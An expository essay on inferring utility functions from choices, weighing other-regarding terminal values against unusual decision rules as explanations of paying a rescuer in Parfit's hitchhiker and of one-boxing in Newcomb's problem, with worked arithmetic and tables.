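# Explaining choices by adding terminal values: what each extra term in a utility function costs

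## Utility functions inferred from choices, and why more than one fits

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. A decision rule turns these numbers and the agent's beliefs into a choice. Economists and decision theorists often work backward, observing choices and looking for a utility function that would have produced them.

Inferring a utility function from choices becomes contentious when people act against their apparent interest. A traveller pays a rescuer who can no longer help him, or a suspect stays silent to protect an accomplice. One way to explain such a choice is to add a term to the utility function, so that the traveller wants the rescuer to have the money and the suspect wants the accomplice to go free. Another is to keep a utility function that covers only the agent's own fortunes, and to explain the choice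 by how the agent decides, or by what the agent believes or has misunderstood. Both explanations can fit the same choices. People who prefer the self-regarding one often appeal to parsimony, the preference for the account that assumes less. Whether the appeal works depends on how much the choices alone had already determined about the utility function, and on what counts as assuming less.

### From choices to numbers

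*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the theory to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility at a time when most of his colleagues thought it unmeasurable. Samuelson replaced it with a consistency condition on purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A over B, meaning one that observers attribute to her from her choices alone. She would contradict that preference if she bought B on another day when A was also within her budget. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to exclude contradictions along whole chains of purchases, and showed that it then had the same implications for demand as the older theory of preference.

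In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed when a utility function can fit a finite record of prices and purchases, which is the data a researcher actually has. Some utility function on which more goods are better fits the record if and only if the record contains no cycle (A chosen over B, B over C, C over A) in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket bought. The requirement that more goods are better is needed because a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any record. When there is no such cycle, Afriat's method also constructs a function that fits, but it is not the only one. Any rescaling that keeps the baskets in order fits equally well, and baskets the shopper never faced can often be ranked in more than one way. Economists who want to predict new choices therefore pick a family of functions in advance, estimate its parameters from the choices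 they have and extrapolate, so their predictions depend partly on the family they picked.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already inferred more from choices by considering gambles with known odds. Suppose a person's preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous (a small enough change in the odds never flips a strict preference) and independent (mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses the preference). Then she chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and her utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. If *u* fits, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does.

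Suppose a week's holiday has a utility of 1 and no holiday has a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between a sure weekend away and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the week and otherwise nothing, the weekend has a utility of 0.7. Multiplying each number by 30 and adding 15 gives 45 for the week, 36 for the weekend and 15 for nothing, and these numbers predict exactly the same choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that the choice of scale matters little unless one wants to treat the numbers as amounts of satisfaction and compare them between people.

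### Descriptions, beliefs and decision rules

We can identify a single utility function from an agent's answers to enough questions about gambles only if we have already settled how to describe the outcomes, what the agent believes and which decision rule the agent follows.

Take descriptions. Dietrich and List discuss an example of Amartya Sen's, in which a dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home politely takes the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples themselves produces both choices, because medium beats small in one and loses to it in the other. Describe the options as "the biggest apple left" and "a more modest apple", and he is perfectly consistent. The price is that several stories now fit: he has complicated preferences over apples-in-settings, or he obeys a norm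 of politeness, or he wants the host's esteem. (An analyst who may redescribe outcomes without limit can make any behaviour at all come out consistent.)

Different assumptions about beliefs and decision rules can also make more than one utility function fit the same choice, even when everyone agrees on the outcomes. Suppose a woman at a crowded buffet reaches for an apple instead of an orange. Three accounts of her choice follow, each assigning utility 0 to coming away empty-handed.

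| Account | Utility of apple / orange | Her estimate of the chance of getting apple / orange | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 10 / 6 | 0.9 / 0.9 | Highest expected utility | Apple (9 against 5.4) |
| Belief | 10 / 10 | 0.9 / 0.54 | Highest expected utility | Apple (9 against 5.4) |
| Caution | 6 / 10 | 0.9 / 0.6 | Smallest chance of empty hands | Apple |

Her single reach for the apple is compatible with her preferring apples, liking both fruits equally or preferring oranges. The taste and belief accounts even give identical expected utilities, since only the product of utility and probability matters to an expected-utility maximiser. On the caution account, an expected-utility maximiser would have chosen the orange (6 against 5.4), but she reaches for the apple because she follows an unusual decision rule.

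Two accounts are observationally equivalent when they predict the same choices in every situation considered, so equivalence depends on which situations those are. The three accounts here are equivalent for her one choice at the buffet. If both fruits were on a plate in front of her, the taste account would predict an apple, the belief account would predict indifference, and the caution account would predict an orange, provided she lets taste break ties. An indifferent person still has to take something, so one trial with the plate is not enough to distinguish the accounts. A quicker test between taste and belief is to offer her a choice between a certain orange and a 90% chance of an apple. The taste account predicts that she takes the gamble (9 against 6), and the belief account predicts that she takes the orange (10 against 9). Either test works only if she believes what she is told about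 the odds and does not suspect, say, that the oranges are for somebody else.

Inferring beliefs from choices too does not fully avoid the problem. Leonard Savage's theory derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences among actions, but the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. That assumption is often sensible, but the analyst supplies it rather than inferring it from the choices.

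### Adding a term for someone else

An agent values something terminally when she wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally when she wants it only because it leads to something else she wants. For example, most people value banknotes instrumentally. Most disputes over apparently unselfish behaviour are about whether people value others' good fortune instrumentally too.

To add an other-regarding term is to let the utility function depend on what happens to someone else. In the simplest version, with *x* for the agent's own money and *y* for the other person's,

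*U = x + w·y*

where *w* is the weight on the other person's outcome. With *w* = 0 the function is purely self-regarding. Suppose a man gives up $1 so that a stranger receives $3. With *w* in the function, the gift makes sense whenever 3*w* exceeds 1, so *w* must be above one third. Now set *w* to zero and suppose instead that he thinks the stranger may later pay him $3 in gratitude. The gift makes sense whenever he puts the chance of that above one third. The arithmetic is the same, with a different letter.

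In principle, we can distinguish the two explanations by looking at a choice where giving cannot benefit him, such as an anonymous gift to someone he will never meet again. He should still give if he values the stranger's gain terminally, but not if he values it only instrumentally. But the test requires him to believe that he cannot benefit and to act on that belief, and a defender of the self-regarding account can always question whether he does.

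### What "cost" can mean

When no available test separates the accounts, one might argue for leaving out the other-regarding term unless it is needed, because it has a "cost". That word can mean at least three different things here.

Making more assumptions may mean needing an extra postulate. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, uses "assumptions" in this sense. The post compares two explanations of why someone repays a rescuer and rejects the one with a terminal value for the rescuer's gain because it makes strictly more assumptions. A footnote adds that assumptions needed by both explanations count against neither, and that further implications of assumptions already made don't count as new ones. This rule is reasonable, but it makes the count depend on what one has already accepted. In the $3 example, the self-regarding account needs a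 belief in repayment. That belief adds nothing to the count if everyone agrees that people generally expect gratitude. Otherwise, each account adds one postulate and the counts are equal.

The cost of an extra term may also be a free parameter, a number such as the weight *w* that the modeller can set to fit the data. A model with an adjustable *w* can fit a man who gives at a ratio of three to one and refuses at two to one (any *w* between one third and one half will do). It could also fit a more generous man who gives at both ratios, or a meaner one who refuses at both, so its success with any of them is less impressive. Formal measures of complexity explicitly penalise this flexibility. But the belief account also has a parameter, the chance of repayment, and if the modeller can set that freely, the belief account has no fewer free parameters.

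The third meaning is a lower prior probability, that is, a lower probability before one looks at the choices. Here people often invoke a theorem, that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts:

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)*

Let A be "he wants money for himself" and B be "he wants the stranger to have money". A-and-B cannot be more probable than A, but this doesn't settle whether the self-regarding account is more probable than the other-regarding one. The rule ranks nested hypotheses, where one includes everything in the other and adds to it. The other-regarding account is A-and-B, and the self-regarding account is A-and-not-B, because it also claims that he wants nothing for the stranger. Neither contains the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. If A has probability 0.95, and B has probability 0.6 given A, the other-regarding account has probability 0.57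 and the self-regarding one 0.38. With 0.2 in place of 0.6, the ranking reverses. These probabilities can't be derived from logic and presumably have to come from what one knows about people.

The penalties for an extra term can even conflict. "*w* is zero" entails "*w* is some number, zero or above", so by the same theorem the claim with the free parameter is at least as probable as the claim without it. For the extra parameter to lower the probability, the comparison must be between "*w* is zero" and "*w* is above zero", which can't both be true.

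### A summary of choices or a claim about the mind

Suppose two utility functions agree on every choice a person would make in any situation. There is a prior dispute about whether any further fact determines which one is hers.

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, are the best-known recent defenders of what philosophers call behaviourism about preference. On Dietrich and List's reading, they hold that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that the theory's content consists solely of its implications for choice. On this view, two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent, and a utility function is a summary of choices. The opposing view, mentalism, is that preferences are real states of mind.

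Dietrich and List are mentalists. They object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. A palaeobiologist, for example, uses fossils as evidence for theories about how life evolved. They also see no good reason to limit the evidence to choices, when one can ask people questions or study them in other ways. Sen's guest could explain why he took the small apple. They argue that the best theories of decision contain components that play the roles of belief and preference, and that scientists ordinarily take the components of their best theories to be real unless they have independent reason to doubt the theories. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, goes further and calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". He takes a preference to be an agent's comparison of alternatives in light of everything she considers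 relevant.

The objection that has given behaviourists most difficulty concerns belief. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict his later choices badly. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter, but only for describing the options. As Beck presents Thoma's proposal, the description must be consistent with what the agent believes and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. Sam chose "what looks like avocado", and the analyst can describe his choice this way without referring to his motives. Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice only because their motives respond to it, so the analyst is still relying on motives. This seems to explain why Thoma's condition works. It is less clear that it refutes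 her, since an analyst can discover that a feature changes a choice by varying the feature, without any view about why.

Thoma also argues from parsimony in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She describes someone who drinks coffee most mornings but would have tea before an important meeting to steady her nerves. A consistent ranking of her options has to mention meetings. But on an ordinary morning she thinks only about coffee, and Thoma sees no reason to think she has a mental attitude to "coffee on a day without a meeting". If we can explain her behaviour just as well by saying that her mental processes lead directly to a choice, without a preference in between, parsimony favours leaving the preference out. The theory then also applies to rats and pigeons, whatever their mental processes are.

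Beck answers that something does get lost. If we watch the woman only on days without meetings, a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice we see, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind those choices. This is an objection to summarising only actual choices. Thoma also allows hypothetical ones, and a summary that includes what the woman would choose before a meeting rules that function out. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, rejects both views and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes.

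What parsimony is evidence of depends on whether a utility function is a summary of choices or a claim about the mind. If it is a summary, a simpler one is shorter and easier to use, and it may predict new choices better. But its simplicity cannot show that the man with the $3 gift is indifferent to the stranger in any sense beyond what he would choose. If it is a claim about the mind, parsimony has to be evidence that he lacks a certain desire, and that requires some reason to expect people to have few desires. Dietrich and List accept Occam's razor, the maxim against postulating unnecessary entities, but they read it as a warning against postulating too few as well as too many. Thoma's version of the argument doesn't support the self-regarding account either. It removes only a mental ranking of fully described outcomes. Ordinary desires, such as the coffee drinker's liking for the taste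 of coffee, stay in the explanation, and the argument gives no particular reason to exclude a desire that the stranger should have money.

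## Paying a rescuer after the rescue: Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A passing driver will take him to the city only if he is going to pay her when they get there. By the time he has to pay, he is safe and she has no way to make him. The thought experiment stipulates that he isn't hoping for anything in return for the money, which would be hard to prove about a real person paying a stranger. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the fare at $1,000 and treat dying as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Their driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

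*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* gives a starker version, in which the driver is Omega, a superbeing that perfectly predicts what the traveller will do. The two never communicate, so the traveller makes no promise. Omega rescues him only if it foresees that he will give it one cent from his bank account once he has recovered, so every traveller it rescues pays. The post's author, SilasBarta, explains in a footnote that he made the price absurdly low to bring out the reader's intuition in favour of paying. He calls this arrangement a "Parfitian filter". More generally, a selection filter is a process that lets through only agents disposed to act in a certain way.

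He then offers two explanations of why a survivor pays:

- **Theory 1a:** The survivor's utility function puts positive weight on benefits to himself and on benefits to Omega, and he gets more utility from Omega's having the cent than from keeping it.
- **Theory 1b:** The survivor's utility function puts weight only on benefits to himself, but he can have only the kind of decision rule that gets through the filter.

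SilasBarta considers the two theories observationally equivalent and rejects 1a because it makes strictly more assumptions. Under the rule in his second footnote, the limit on decision rules in 1b counts against neither theory, because a believer in 1a has to accept it too: Omega leaves non-payers in the desert whatever they want. The only additional assumption left appears to be the extra desire in 1a. He later uses the same argument about accomplices and parents, so much of his case depends on whether it works for the cent.

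### What a desire to pay has to look like

In its simplest form, Theory 1a uses the function from the $3 gift, *U = x + w·y*, where *x* is the survivor's money and *y* is Omega's. That gift was tripled before it reached the stranger, so a weight just above one third could explain it. The cent paid to Omega isn't multiplied, so paying changes the survivor's utility by 0.01*w* − 0.01. This is positive only if *w* is greater than 1, which means the survivor must care more about Omega's money than about his own.

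The second cent counts for as much as the first, so any weight large enough to explain the payment also makes the survivor give away everything he owns, which is absurd. With *w* = 1.5 and $20,000 in the bank, he gains half a cent's worth of utility by paying the cent and $10,000 worth by emptying the account.

One repair is to have the survivor value Omega's gains less as they grow. If he values Omega's first cent at two of his own cents and each later one at only half a cent, he pays one cent and stops. But these values fix the amount he most wants to give, regardless of what Omega requires. If Omega had required $1,000, the survivor would still have preferred to give one cent, and Omega would have foreseen this and left him. A survivor who would pay the price, whether it was one cent or $1,000, can't be maximising a fixed function of his own money and Omega's, unless he happens to be indifferent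 between the amounts.

So the extra term has to depend on the rescue and the price. For example, the survivor might get a bonus of *g* from paying what his rescuer required, and would then pay whenever *g* exceeds the price. This is a recognisable human motive, something like gratitude or a sense of debt. It is also more elaborate than Theory 1a as stated, because the function now has to specify who benefits, what that person did and how much is due, and *g* is a free parameter. SilasBarta is therefore right that explaining the payment through the survivor's desires takes some work, but it takes more than his one-sentence version of 1a suggests.

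Perplexed, a commenter on the post, proposed an aversion to breaking promises instead. On this account, the hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver, an ordinary person, reads his body language and decides that he is probably sincere. The hitchhiker then pays because breaking the promise would lower his utility more than paying the fare. Perplexed thought that natural selection had given people a roughly rational decision theory and had done its fine-tuning on what they want, how badly they lie and how well they read one another. On this view, textbook decision theory would not need to change.

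SilasBarta replied that being bad at lying and disliking broken promises are themselves traits that a filter would favour. He also pointed out that his version contains no promise, so explaining it would require saying that the survivor terminally values keeping "a promise that was never received". He expected each new case to need another value invented for it. Perplexed thought a silent and infallible rescuer was too unrealistic to consider, since people would have faced selection only in situations where somebody actually promised something. The promise term does fail in the silent version, but nobody has ever observed anyone paying a silent superbeing, so it's not clear how much this failure counts against a theory of human motives.

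### Situations in which the accounts disagree

The two theories are observationally equivalent for a survivor who faces the predictor that rescued him. They come apart elsewhere. Another commenter on the post imagined "Nomega", a predictor that was never at the scene and never gave anyone a ride. A self-regarding survivor has no reason to pay Nomega, whether his decision rule is ordinary or exotic. A survivor who simply likes predictors to have money should pay it. (If he likes only Omega, let Omega itself ask for a cent from a traveller who walked out of the desert unaided.)

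The Nomega case is evidence against a plain regard for the predictor, but a survivor who is grateful for being alive would also refuse Nomega. We can separate gratitude from an unusual decision rule only by changing the rescuer's policy. The rescuer might save everybody and ask for the cent afterwards, or save only those who will later burn a cent, even though burning it benefits nobody.

| Situation | Regard for the predictor's gain | Gratitude to a rescuer | Aversion to breaking promises | Self-regard, with a rule that considers what the rescue depended on |
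|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega saves only those who will pay a cent; nobody speaks | Survives and pays | Survives and pays | Dies in the desert | Survives and pays |
| The same, but the traveller promises to pay | Survives and pays | Survives and pays | Survives and pays | Survives and pays |
| A predictor that rescued nobody asks for a cent | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Omega saves everyone, then asks for a cent | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
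| Omega saves only those who will burn a cent | Dies in the desert | Dies in the desert | Dies in the desert | Survives and burns it |

The table assumes that each motive works alone and that gratitude means wanting the rescuer to gain. Someone grateful enough to do anything the rescuer likes would burn the cent too. Some of these differences are also hard to observe because Omega predicts perfectly. In the last situation, no survivor refuses to burn the cent, because Omega left behind everyone who would have refused, so the evidence is in who was left behind.

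Raising the fare gives another test. Perplexed remarked that he had rarely met anyone who wouldn't break a promise if the stakes were high enough, and inferred that breaking a promise has a finite disutility. If that disutility is worth $5,000 to a traveller who has no other reason to pay, he will pay fares up to $5,000 and no more.

A self-regarding traveller who considers what the rescue depended on has a much higher limit. Say the predictor is right with probability *p*, so that it saves payers with probability *p* and refusers with probability 1 − *p*, and let the fare be *c*. Someone who will pay expects to lose (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + *p·c*. Someone who will refuse expects to lose *p* × 1,000,000. It is therefore better to be a payer whenever

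*c < 1,000,000 × (2p − 1) / p*

With *p* at 0.99, this allows fares up to about $989,900. At 0.6 it still allows about $333,000, which bears out SilasBarta's comment that paying would remain optimal if Omega were only 60 per cent accurate. So a series of drivers with different fares could in principle distinguish the two travellers, although the one with the aversion to breaking promises would probably die if the fare were high.

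### Decision rules that lead to payment

A self-regarding survivor still needs some way of arriving at the decision to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the available rules with one formula. An agent who has observed *x* chooses the act *a* with the highest

*EU(a) = Σ P(a → o; x) · U(o)*

where *P(a → o; x)* is the probability of outcome *o* in the hypothetical scenario in which the agent does *a*. The rules differ in how the agent constructs that scenario.

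An agent who follows causal decision theory compares acts by what they cause and holds everything else fixed. By the time the survivor reaches the city, the rescue has already happened, and paying can't affect it. Paying would only make him $1,000 poorer, so he keeps the money.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent asks how good it would be to learn that he was going to do *a*, given everything he has observed. He has observed that he is in the city, so learning that he will pay can't make it more likely that he was rescued. It would only tell him that he will be $1,000 poorer, so he refuses too. If he foresees this while still in the desert, he can't honestly say he will pay, and the driver detects the lie and leaves him there.

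(Omega's perfection produces a curiosity here. An evidential survivor who is certain that Omega never errs must give probability zero to his refusing, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave acts with probability zero out of the evidential comparison. Only paying remains, so he pays. Any doubt about Omega, however small, removes this escape.)

SilasBarta looks for a self-regarding reason to pay in *Good and Real* (2006), in which the computer scientist Gary Drescher tries to show how choice and ethics can exist in a purely mechanical universe. SilasBarta takes from the book the idea of a subjunctive acausal means–end link. An ordinary means–end link is causal, as when I put a coin in a machine to make a drink come out. An acausal link connects a choice to a goal that the choice doesn't cause, but that would not have come about if the choice had been different. The survivor's payment doesn't cause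 his rescue, but Omega would not have rescued him if he were going to refuse to pay.

Drescher (2009), in the conference talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, gives an example without a superbeing. It assumes a deterministic universe and calls a state of that universe "P" if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have been P, he need only raise his hand now. Doing so doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but he can't reasonably expect to raise his hand and find that the past was not P. He argues that it would be a mistake to leave his hand down because the past is unalterable. On this reasoning, it can make sense to act for the sake of something one can't cause, even something one already knows to be the case. Drescher warned that his arguments were intuitive and that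 a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be the case if", which he did not present.

Yudkowsky and Soares go some way towards such a theory. Under their functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Two calculators give the same answer to the same sum, even though neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other giving it too. The driver who forecasts the traveller's decision has, in effect, worked through the same function in advance. So when the rescued traveller imagines refusing to pay, he must also imagine that the driver foresaw the refusal and left him to die. He pays because dying is worse than losing $1,000.

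This does require him to imagine something impossible. If the function outputs "pay", it does so as a matter of logic, and no consistent scenario exists in which the same function returns "refuse". Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. That may be enough for a theory of how one ought to decide, but an explanation of why a particular man paid must also credit him with at least a rough version of the ability.

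SilasBarta answers that the survivor needn't be aware of the means–end link. The post quotes a passage from *Good and Real* in which Drescher speculates that natural selection favoured mental machinery that recognises means–end links even when they aren't causal. On this account, people who don't recognise these links explicitly feel instead that others deserve good treatment, and the survivor experiences the link as gratitude.

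If this is right, a survivor's sincere report of gratitude no longer supports Theory 1a. But Theory 1b also becomes hard to separate from 1a. If gratitude makes the survivor want his rescuer to have the money, and he wants this for its own sake, he has a terminal value by the ordinary definition. For a mentalist, 1b would then explain how the survivor came to have the desire that 1a describes, so the two theories would no longer be rivals.

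### What the filter leaves open

Omega's policy guarantees that survivors pay, but it does not determine why they pay. One commenter pressed SilasBarta on this, complaining that the post never specified a decision theory, or even a category of them, that would pass Omega's filter. SilasBarta answered that he had specified a category, namely decision theories that give weight to acausal links. The commenter thought this was nearly a tautology, because such a filter by definition removes theories that give those links zero weight, and "non-zero" covers a wide range. Perplexed asked how much weight the links should get, and whether working it out required knowing our evolutionary history. SilasBarta considered the exact weight beyond the post's scope.

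He also saw little point in narrowing the category, because Omega cares only about what the survivor does. He wrote that it makes no difference whether survivors pay because they feel honour-bound, are overcome with gratitude, fear eternal hellfire or just like transferring money to beings like Omega.

That last motive is Theory 1a. If a liking for Omega's gain can get a traveller through the filter, then getting through is no evidence against that liking. Both theories share the limit on decision rules, so setting it aside leaves 1b with only the claim that the survivor wants nothing for Omega. This claim alone doesn't explain the payment, because a selfish man who reasons causally would refuse to pay. Theory 1b works only if he reasons in some other way or has some compulsion to pay, and this is an assumption about his mind just as much as a liking for Omega would be.

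In the same discussion, Perplexed told a story about a robot running out of battery in the desert. A motorist stops, checks the model number, reads online that this model doesn't reciprocate, and drives on. Suppose the manufacturer wants the next model to do better. One engineer might add a reward for repaying helpers to the robot's utility function. Another might leave the utility function alone and rewrite the planning software so that the robot takes into account what motorists can find out about it. Motorists would rescue either robot. Someone who knew only that the new model gets rescued and pays couldn't tell which change the manufacturer had made.

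Suppose, for example, that of 100 travellers, 60 would refuse to pay, 30 would pay out of gratitude, and 10 care only about themselves but follow functional decision theory, as in Theory 1b. Omega rescues the 40 who would pay, and all 40 do. The chance that a given survivor fits Theory 1b is 25 per cent, up from 10 per cent for a traveller picked at random, but the chance of gratitude has risen by the same factor, from 30 to 75 per cent. Gratitude is therefore still three times as common as the functional rule. We learn nothing more from seeing a survivor pay, because they all pay. To find Theory 1b the more probable explanation, we must already have believed that selfish functional reasoners were more common than grateful people.

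Real filters are also less reliable than Omega. As another commenter pointed out, an organism that fools the filter does better than one that pays, and evolution has produced many arms races between signals and fakes. Where fakes get through, survivors are not even guaranteed to pay.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, also has a predictor but involves no rescue, so the agent has no debt to repay and nobody to thank. She can take two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

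A causal reasoner takes both. Whatever is in box B is already there, and in either case both boxes contain $1,000 more than box B alone. An evidential reasoner treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, she expects *p* × 1,000,000 from taking one box and (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 from taking two. The first is larger when

*2p × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000*

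which means that *p* must exceed 0.5005. At 99 per cent accuracy the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000. A predictor barely better than a coin would be good enough.

A functional reasoner also takes one box, and with the same numbers, but her reason is that the prediction depends on the function she is computing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with the smoking lesion problem, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes because the lesion doesn't work by predicting her decision, and a causal reasoner smokes as well. "Self-regarding with an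 unusual decision rule" therefore describes at least two kinds of one-boxer, who choose differently in other problems.

What would an account like Theory 1a look like here? The predictor might be pleased to have predicted correctly, and the agent might value this. Suppose she is a causal reasoner, and that the predictor's being right is worth *v* dollars to her. Let *q* be her credence (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that the predictor expected her to take one box. If she takes one box, she gets the million with probability *q*, and the predictor turns out right with probability *q*. If she takes both, she gets the million with the same probability *q*, because for her the choice makes no difference to the prediction. She also gets the $1,000, and the predictor turns out right with probability 1 − *q*. The expected values are

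*One box: 1,000,000q + vq*

*Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000 + v(1 − q)*

The million cancels out. She takes one box only if

*v(2q − 1) > 1,000*

| Credence *q* that the predictor expected one-boxing | What the predictor's being right must be worth to her |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | More than about $1,020 |
| 0.75 | More than $2,000 |
| 0.6 | More than $5,000 |
| 0.51 | More than $50,000 |
| 0.5 or lower | No amount is enough |

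So the extra value doesn't explain one-boxing by itself. She must also be fairly confident that the predictor expected her to take one box, and this confidence will probably depend on what she expects of herself. Suppose *v* is $5,000 and she trusts the predictor. If she is nearly sure she will take one box, *q* is about 0.99 and the left side of the inequality is 4,900, so she takes one box. If she is nearly sure she will take both, *q* is about 0.01 and the left side is −4,900, so she takes both. The same values and decision rule can therefore lead to either choice, depending on which one she expected to make.

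Other added terms could also make her leave the $1,000 behind. Valuing the predictor's money with a weight above 1 would do so, but it would also make her want to hand back the million, just as the hitchhiker would want to empty his bank account. A distaste for taking both boxes, worth more than $1,000 to her, would make her leave the money without any belief about the prediction. It is hard to think of a reason to expect anyone to have that distaste.

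Changing the prizes would distinguish a one-boxer who follows evidential or functional decision theory from one who wants the predictor to be right. If both prizes double, an evidential reasoner still needs an accuracy of 0.5005 to take one box, but the causal reasoner now needs *v*(2*q* − 1) to exceed $2,000. If only the smaller prize changes, to $100,000, the evidential reasoner still takes one box whenever the accuracy is above 0.55, but a causal reasoner with *v* at $5,000 takes both boxes no matter how confident she is.

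The decision rules lead to different choices when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, since her choice is no longer evidence about anything she cares about. A functional reasoner still leaves the $1,000. A causal reasoner with *v* above $1,000 also leaves it, because she can see that the predictor expected her to take one box and her *q* is now 1.

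Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, observes that causal and evidential reasoners both tend to end up poor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. He suggests that the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about what to vary in an imagined experiment. If we vary the acts and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theories that people follow, and let the predictor respond to them, those who follow a one-boxing theory tend to get a million dollars and the rest tend to get a thousand.

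Omega's filter in the desert is an experiment of the second sort, since Omega responds to what people are disposed to do. This may be a good argument for adopting a decision theory that recommends paying, but it is a much weaker argument about what survivors want. A causal reasoner with enough gratitude survives and ends up one cent poorer, as does a functional reasoner with none, so an experimenter who recorded only these outcomes could not tell them apart.

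### Whether a decision rule is a free assumption

Perplexed objected to using both utilities and constraints when utilities alone would do. He also asked how anyone could discover the constraints, and doubted that SilasBarta could construct a "revealed constraint" algorithm analogous to revealed preference. SilasBarta replied that people may prefer different complications but can't each choose their own measure of complexity, and that adding terminal values means making strictly more assumptions.

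Later in the comments on the post, after the discussion moved on to parents, Perplexed said he accepted SilasBarta's argument that Occam's razor was neutral between the two sides. SilasBarta denied having argued this. He had claimed only that the razor was neutral about the limit on decision rules, which both sides need. He did not think it was neutral about additional terms in the utility function.

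The second footnote gives SilasBarta a possible defence against the charge that 1b needs a mechanism of its own. Under its rule, implications of existing assumptions don't count as additional assumptions. If a survivor cares only about himself and has passed through the filter, it follows that something other than ordinary causal reasoning makes him pay. But Perplexed could use the same rule. If a survivor reasons causally and has passed through the filter, it follows that he wants something besides his own money, or has a peculiar belief such as the one about hellfire. The rule therefore supports whichever side's starting assumption is accepted. SilasBarta starts from self-regarding values and Perplexed from textbook decision theory, and the one-cent payment doesn't show which is the proper starting point.

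SilasBarta based his argument on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* presents it as an extension of causal networks in which the decision-maker appears as one of several correlated computations. SilasBarta stressed that an agent who follows this theory needs no new values such as honour. She changes only the probabilities she attaches to outcomes when she considers each act.

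Yudkowsky and Soares see the matter the same way. They quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and do not compete as theories of value. But they rely on a theorem of Joyce's in which the constraints on those hypothetical probabilities are, in their words, "a free parameter". By this theorem, an agent with suitably consistent preferences will maximise expected utility under some set of constraints, but the theorem doesn't specify which set. Someone who fits a utility function to a survivor's behaviour can therefore adjust the constraints as well as the utilities, and moving an adjustment from the utilities to the probabilities doesn't remove it.

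The better argument for SilasBarta's side is that one decision rule might replace many values. He lists honour, gratitude and "non-backstabbing" as terms that people would otherwise have to add one at a time. If a single rule correctly predicted when people act honourably, gratefully and loyally, it could well be the more economical explanation, even though it has no advantage in explaining any single payment. That would depend on whether people follow the rule consistently.

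Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In each case, a predictor provides something worth $1,000,000 if and only if it expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers have the intuition that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares wonder whether this is because one story makes death vivid and the other makes the money vivid, or because the hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved his life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust as a guide to rational choice.

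The same intuitions may be more useful as a guide to what moves people. Someone who follows functional decision theory would give up the $1,000 in both cases. Someone who pays out of gratitude, or because he gave his word, would pay the driver and take both boxes, which is the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But these are philosophers' intuitions about what is rational, so they are weak evidence about what most people would do with a real $1,000.

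## Staying silent for an accomplice: the prisoner's dilemma

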